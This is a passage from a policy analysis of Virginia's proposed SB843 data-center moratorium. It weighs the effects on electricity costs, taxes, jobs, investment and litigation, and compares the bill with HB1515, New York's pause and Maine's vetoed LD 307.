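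Waiting would also reduce the risk of stranded costs. By 2030, planners would know how quickly today's contracts had turned into actual demand. If data centers filled slowly or AI companies cut their spending, Dominion could cancel plants it hadn't started but might already have built without a pause. If demand turned out as high as PJM expects, though, Virginia would have lost three years of approvals.

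Some supporters want more than SB843 offers. At a rally in Hanover County in November, more than a dozen organizations asked the state to stop new grid connections as well as permits. Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County told Heckt, "We don't have six months, we don't have a year." SB843 would start more than seven months after she said that, and a developer with all its permits could keep building. An immediate stop would affect demand more but also leave more half-finished buildings and more equipment without customers.

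The campaign's test for ending a pause is also very strict, because it requires shielding other customers from "any data center-related increases in electricity costs", including market costs. Virginia can make data centers pay for their own substations, but it can't fully shield households from a wholesale price that data centers in Ohio also affect. A pause that depended on meeting that condition might never end, a problem SB843 avoids by setting a fixed end date.

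### Taxes and jobs

The Data Center Coalition says a moratorium would send investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue elsewhere. Its spokesperson, Nicole Riley, told Heckt that states risk these losses when they signal they are "closed for business". She said many local governments, business leaders, economic developers and labor unions also oppose a statewide pause.

Data centers should bring Loudoun County $1.3 billion in taxes this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is roughly $3,000 for each resident, far more than the few dollars a month that data centers probably add to a household's electricity bill. But a family in a county without data centers also pays the higher bill and gets none of Loudoun's property tax revenue.

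SB843 wouldn't take away that $1.3 billion, because existing data centers would keep paying. Loudoun would collect more as companies filled buildings they had already started, but it would lose some of its later growth. A rural county that has planned its budget around a first data center could lose much more, at least until 2030.

Opponents of the industry told Sowers that its tax exemptions cost much more than it pays in property taxes. The comparison is fair for Virginia as a whole, but the state gives up most of the money from the sales tax exemption, while counties collect the property tax. With fewer new data centers, the state would give up less sales tax and counties would collect less property tax, so the pause might help the state budget and hurt county budgets.

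A pause would make little difference to the new electricity consumption tax. The Virginia General Assembly capped how much of the revenue the state can keep, and data centers' payments will probably reach that cap before the tax expires in June 2028, with or without a pause.

JLARC estimated that the data center industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, ArcaMax reports. JLARC found that most of the benefit comes from construction, which a pause would eventually interrupt. For example, the developer of a proposed data center in Maine expected up to 1,000 construction jobs but only 150 permanent ones.

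Construction workers would still have approved projects to finish when the pause began in July 2027, so they wouldn't all lose their jobs then. The work would decline toward the end of the decade and recover only gradually after July 2030, as counties began approving projects again. Some electricians and builders could work on power lines, solar farms or housing instead, but probably not all, and not always in the same place.

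### Would investment leave, and would bills rise?

Some investment would certainly leave Virginia. PJM already expects faster growth in other states, and a company training an AI model has little reason to wait three years for a site in Prince William County. Companies that need to be close to Northern Virginia's networks and customers would be more likely to wait or rent space in existing buildings. Owners of those buildings could charge higher rents, so a pause would benefit part of the industry.

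Supporters want Virginia to lose some projects, since a data center in Ohio doesn't need a substation in Culpeper. Riley's argument is stronger about the period after the pause, because a company that builds a large campus elsewhere may keep expanding there, and Virginia can't count on getting it back in 2030.

The industry also argues that large customers help pay for the existing grid. Their contribution matters most if Dominion has already built equipment for data centers that the pause then delays. In the earlier example of a utility with one million households, the households together pay $440 million a year for the network if the new data centers open and everyone shares the cost of the new line, but $550 million if the utility builds the line and the data centers can't open. The delay costs each household about $9.17 a month for as long as it lasts.

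Contracts can reduce that loss. A data center that agreed to minimum charges may still owe them while its building stands empty, though it could argue that it shouldn't have to pay if the state prevented it from opening. SB843 would need to address these customers explicitly. The example also applies only to equipment the utility has already bought. If a pause lets Dominion avoid an expensive plant, households can be better off without the new customers.

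### Legal challenges

Developers who already have some of their approvals would have the strongest grounds to sue. Virginia law protects a landowner who relies in good faith on a significant government approval and spends substantial money because of it. A company that won a rezoning for a specific data center in 2025 and then spent millions on the site could argue that the state can't refuse its site plan in 2027. The General Assembly can change that law, but the state and federal constitutions also protect property.

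Landowners would have a harder time winning a claim that the state had "taken" their land by banning data centers on it. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered moratoriums that had stopped building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. It ruled that a temporary ban doesn't automatically entitle owners to compensation. Courts have to weigh the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of government action.

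The decision helps Virginia, especially because owners could still use their land for something else. But the Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism, and SB843's would last 36 months. The legislature could lower the legal risk by exempting projects that had already been rezoned, but the pause would then be less effective because more data centers could go ahead.

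### Public support and local governments

The campaign for a moratorium has grown quickly. Hundreds of people rallied for one in Richmond on October 24 (Nwoko, 2026, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*). The Chesapeake Bay Foundation, which did not support a moratorium in the 2026 session, joined the Hanover rally in November. Jay Ford, its Virginia policy manager, told Heckt that this showed how far the issue had moved. Some groups at that rally had stood beside Governor Spanberger when she presented her own plan.

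Rallies show that some people care a great deal, but they don't show what most Virginians want. In a Christopher Newport University poll cited by Cardinal News, 63% of residents wanted new data centers to get their energy from renewable or nuclear sources, but someone can hold that view and still want the data centers. Several comments from Goochland County to the Virginia House of Delegates supported an earlier moratorium bill, HB1515. One commenter asked for a pause on zoning and siting until PJM's infrastructure is ready, and suggested building data centers along interstates next to power lines.

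Even local governments that are wary of data centers have reasons to oppose a statewide pause, because they would lose revenue and control over a land use decision. They can already turn down a rezoning. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 20 US projects, worth about $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed from late March to June 2025, and named local opposition and changes in tax policy as key factors (VPM News, 2026). But a county has much less power over a by-right project like the one in Hanover, and it can't stop a neighboring county from approving a campus that needs transmission lines through the first county's land.

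### Other ways to design a pause

Virginia legislators have several moratorium bills to consider in 2027, including Delegate Shin's HB1515, which a House subcommittee voted in February 2026 to carry over to the next session. New York has a pause in force, and Maine came close to adopting one.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB843 | Local and state approvals | July 1, 2030 | Filed for 2027 |
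| HB1515 | Final local approvals | When utilities meet pending connection requests, or July 1, 2028, if sooner | Carried over to 2027 |
| New York's executive order | Discretionary state environmental permits, 50 MW and above | When the state finishes an environmental study, probably in about a year | In force since July 2026 |
| New York Legislature's bill | Permits, 20 MW and above | After one year | Passed in June 2026 |
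| Maine's LD 307 | Permits, above 20 MW | November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 |

HB1515, a Virginia General Assembly bill, ties the pause more closely to the grid. The bill would bar localities from giving final approval to a new data center until utilities had met all pending data center requests for "interconnection to distribution service". It is sensible to connect the projects already waiting before approving more.

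The pause would almost certainly end on the fixed date in July 2028, because Dominion had about 43 GW at the engineering or construction stage in October 2026 and couldn't connect all of it by then. If HB1515 passed in 2027 and took effect that July, the pause would last only one year. The wording could cause disputes, because many large data centers connect directly to the transmission network and the bill doesn't define which requests count as pending. The bill wouldn't stop the SCC or DEQ from issuing permits.

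A three-year pause would still cover the SCC's 2027 rate review and much of its work on connection charges. It would remove about a third as many approvals as SB843 and do less harm to construction and investment. But it would leave little time to finish new transmission lines, and developers could submit their applications and wait, since the bill bars only final approval.

New York linked its pause to an ongoing Department of Public Service study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air quality and nearby communities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the order on July 14, 2026. According to King's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026), she wants to use the time to write rules that protect the environment and ratepayers. The order has no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026), and it exempts data centers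 used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education.

The New York order is much narrower than SB843. It pauses permits from one state agency and does not prohibit data center development, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting*. The legislature's bill would have covered smaller data centers, but Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it after she signed the order. New York also had less data center demand to pause. According to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, the state's grid operator had nearly 12 GW of data center requests in May 2026. Dominion alone had more than 12 GW under its firmest contracts that October.

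Virginia could keep a deadline for the pause and also require the State Corporation Commission to study who pays for data centers, as Perry's earlier bills proposed. This would give the commission a clear task. As reported, SB843's pause would end in July 2030 whether or not the state had written better rules.

A moratorium can fail over one popular project, as Maine's did. Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24, 2026, although she said a temporary moratorium was "appropriate". She objected because the bill had no exemption for a data center at a former paper mill in Jay, according to Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The developer valued the project at $550 million, as Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* reports. Nearly all Democratic legislators had backed the bill, but it fell well short of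 the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Maine has only nine data centers, while Virginia has about 280 planned or proposed, and many counties could make the same argument for exempting a project of their own. A few narrow exemptions might persuade Spanberger to sign the bill, but each one would add electricity demand and give developers good reason to ask for more.

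### Evidence from pauses so far

New York's pause is less than five months old, too recent to show an effect on electricity demand or bills. Maine's never took effect.

Virginia had its own partial test of a pause in July 2022, when Dominion told developers in eastern Loudoun that a shortage of transmission would delay new connections, in some cases for years. Dominion's data center demand still grew in 2023, only somewhat more slowly than in 2021, as customers filled buildings that already had power. Developers could also build elsewhere in Virginia then. SB843 would prevent that, so growth would probably slow more than it did after 2022, but with a similar lag.
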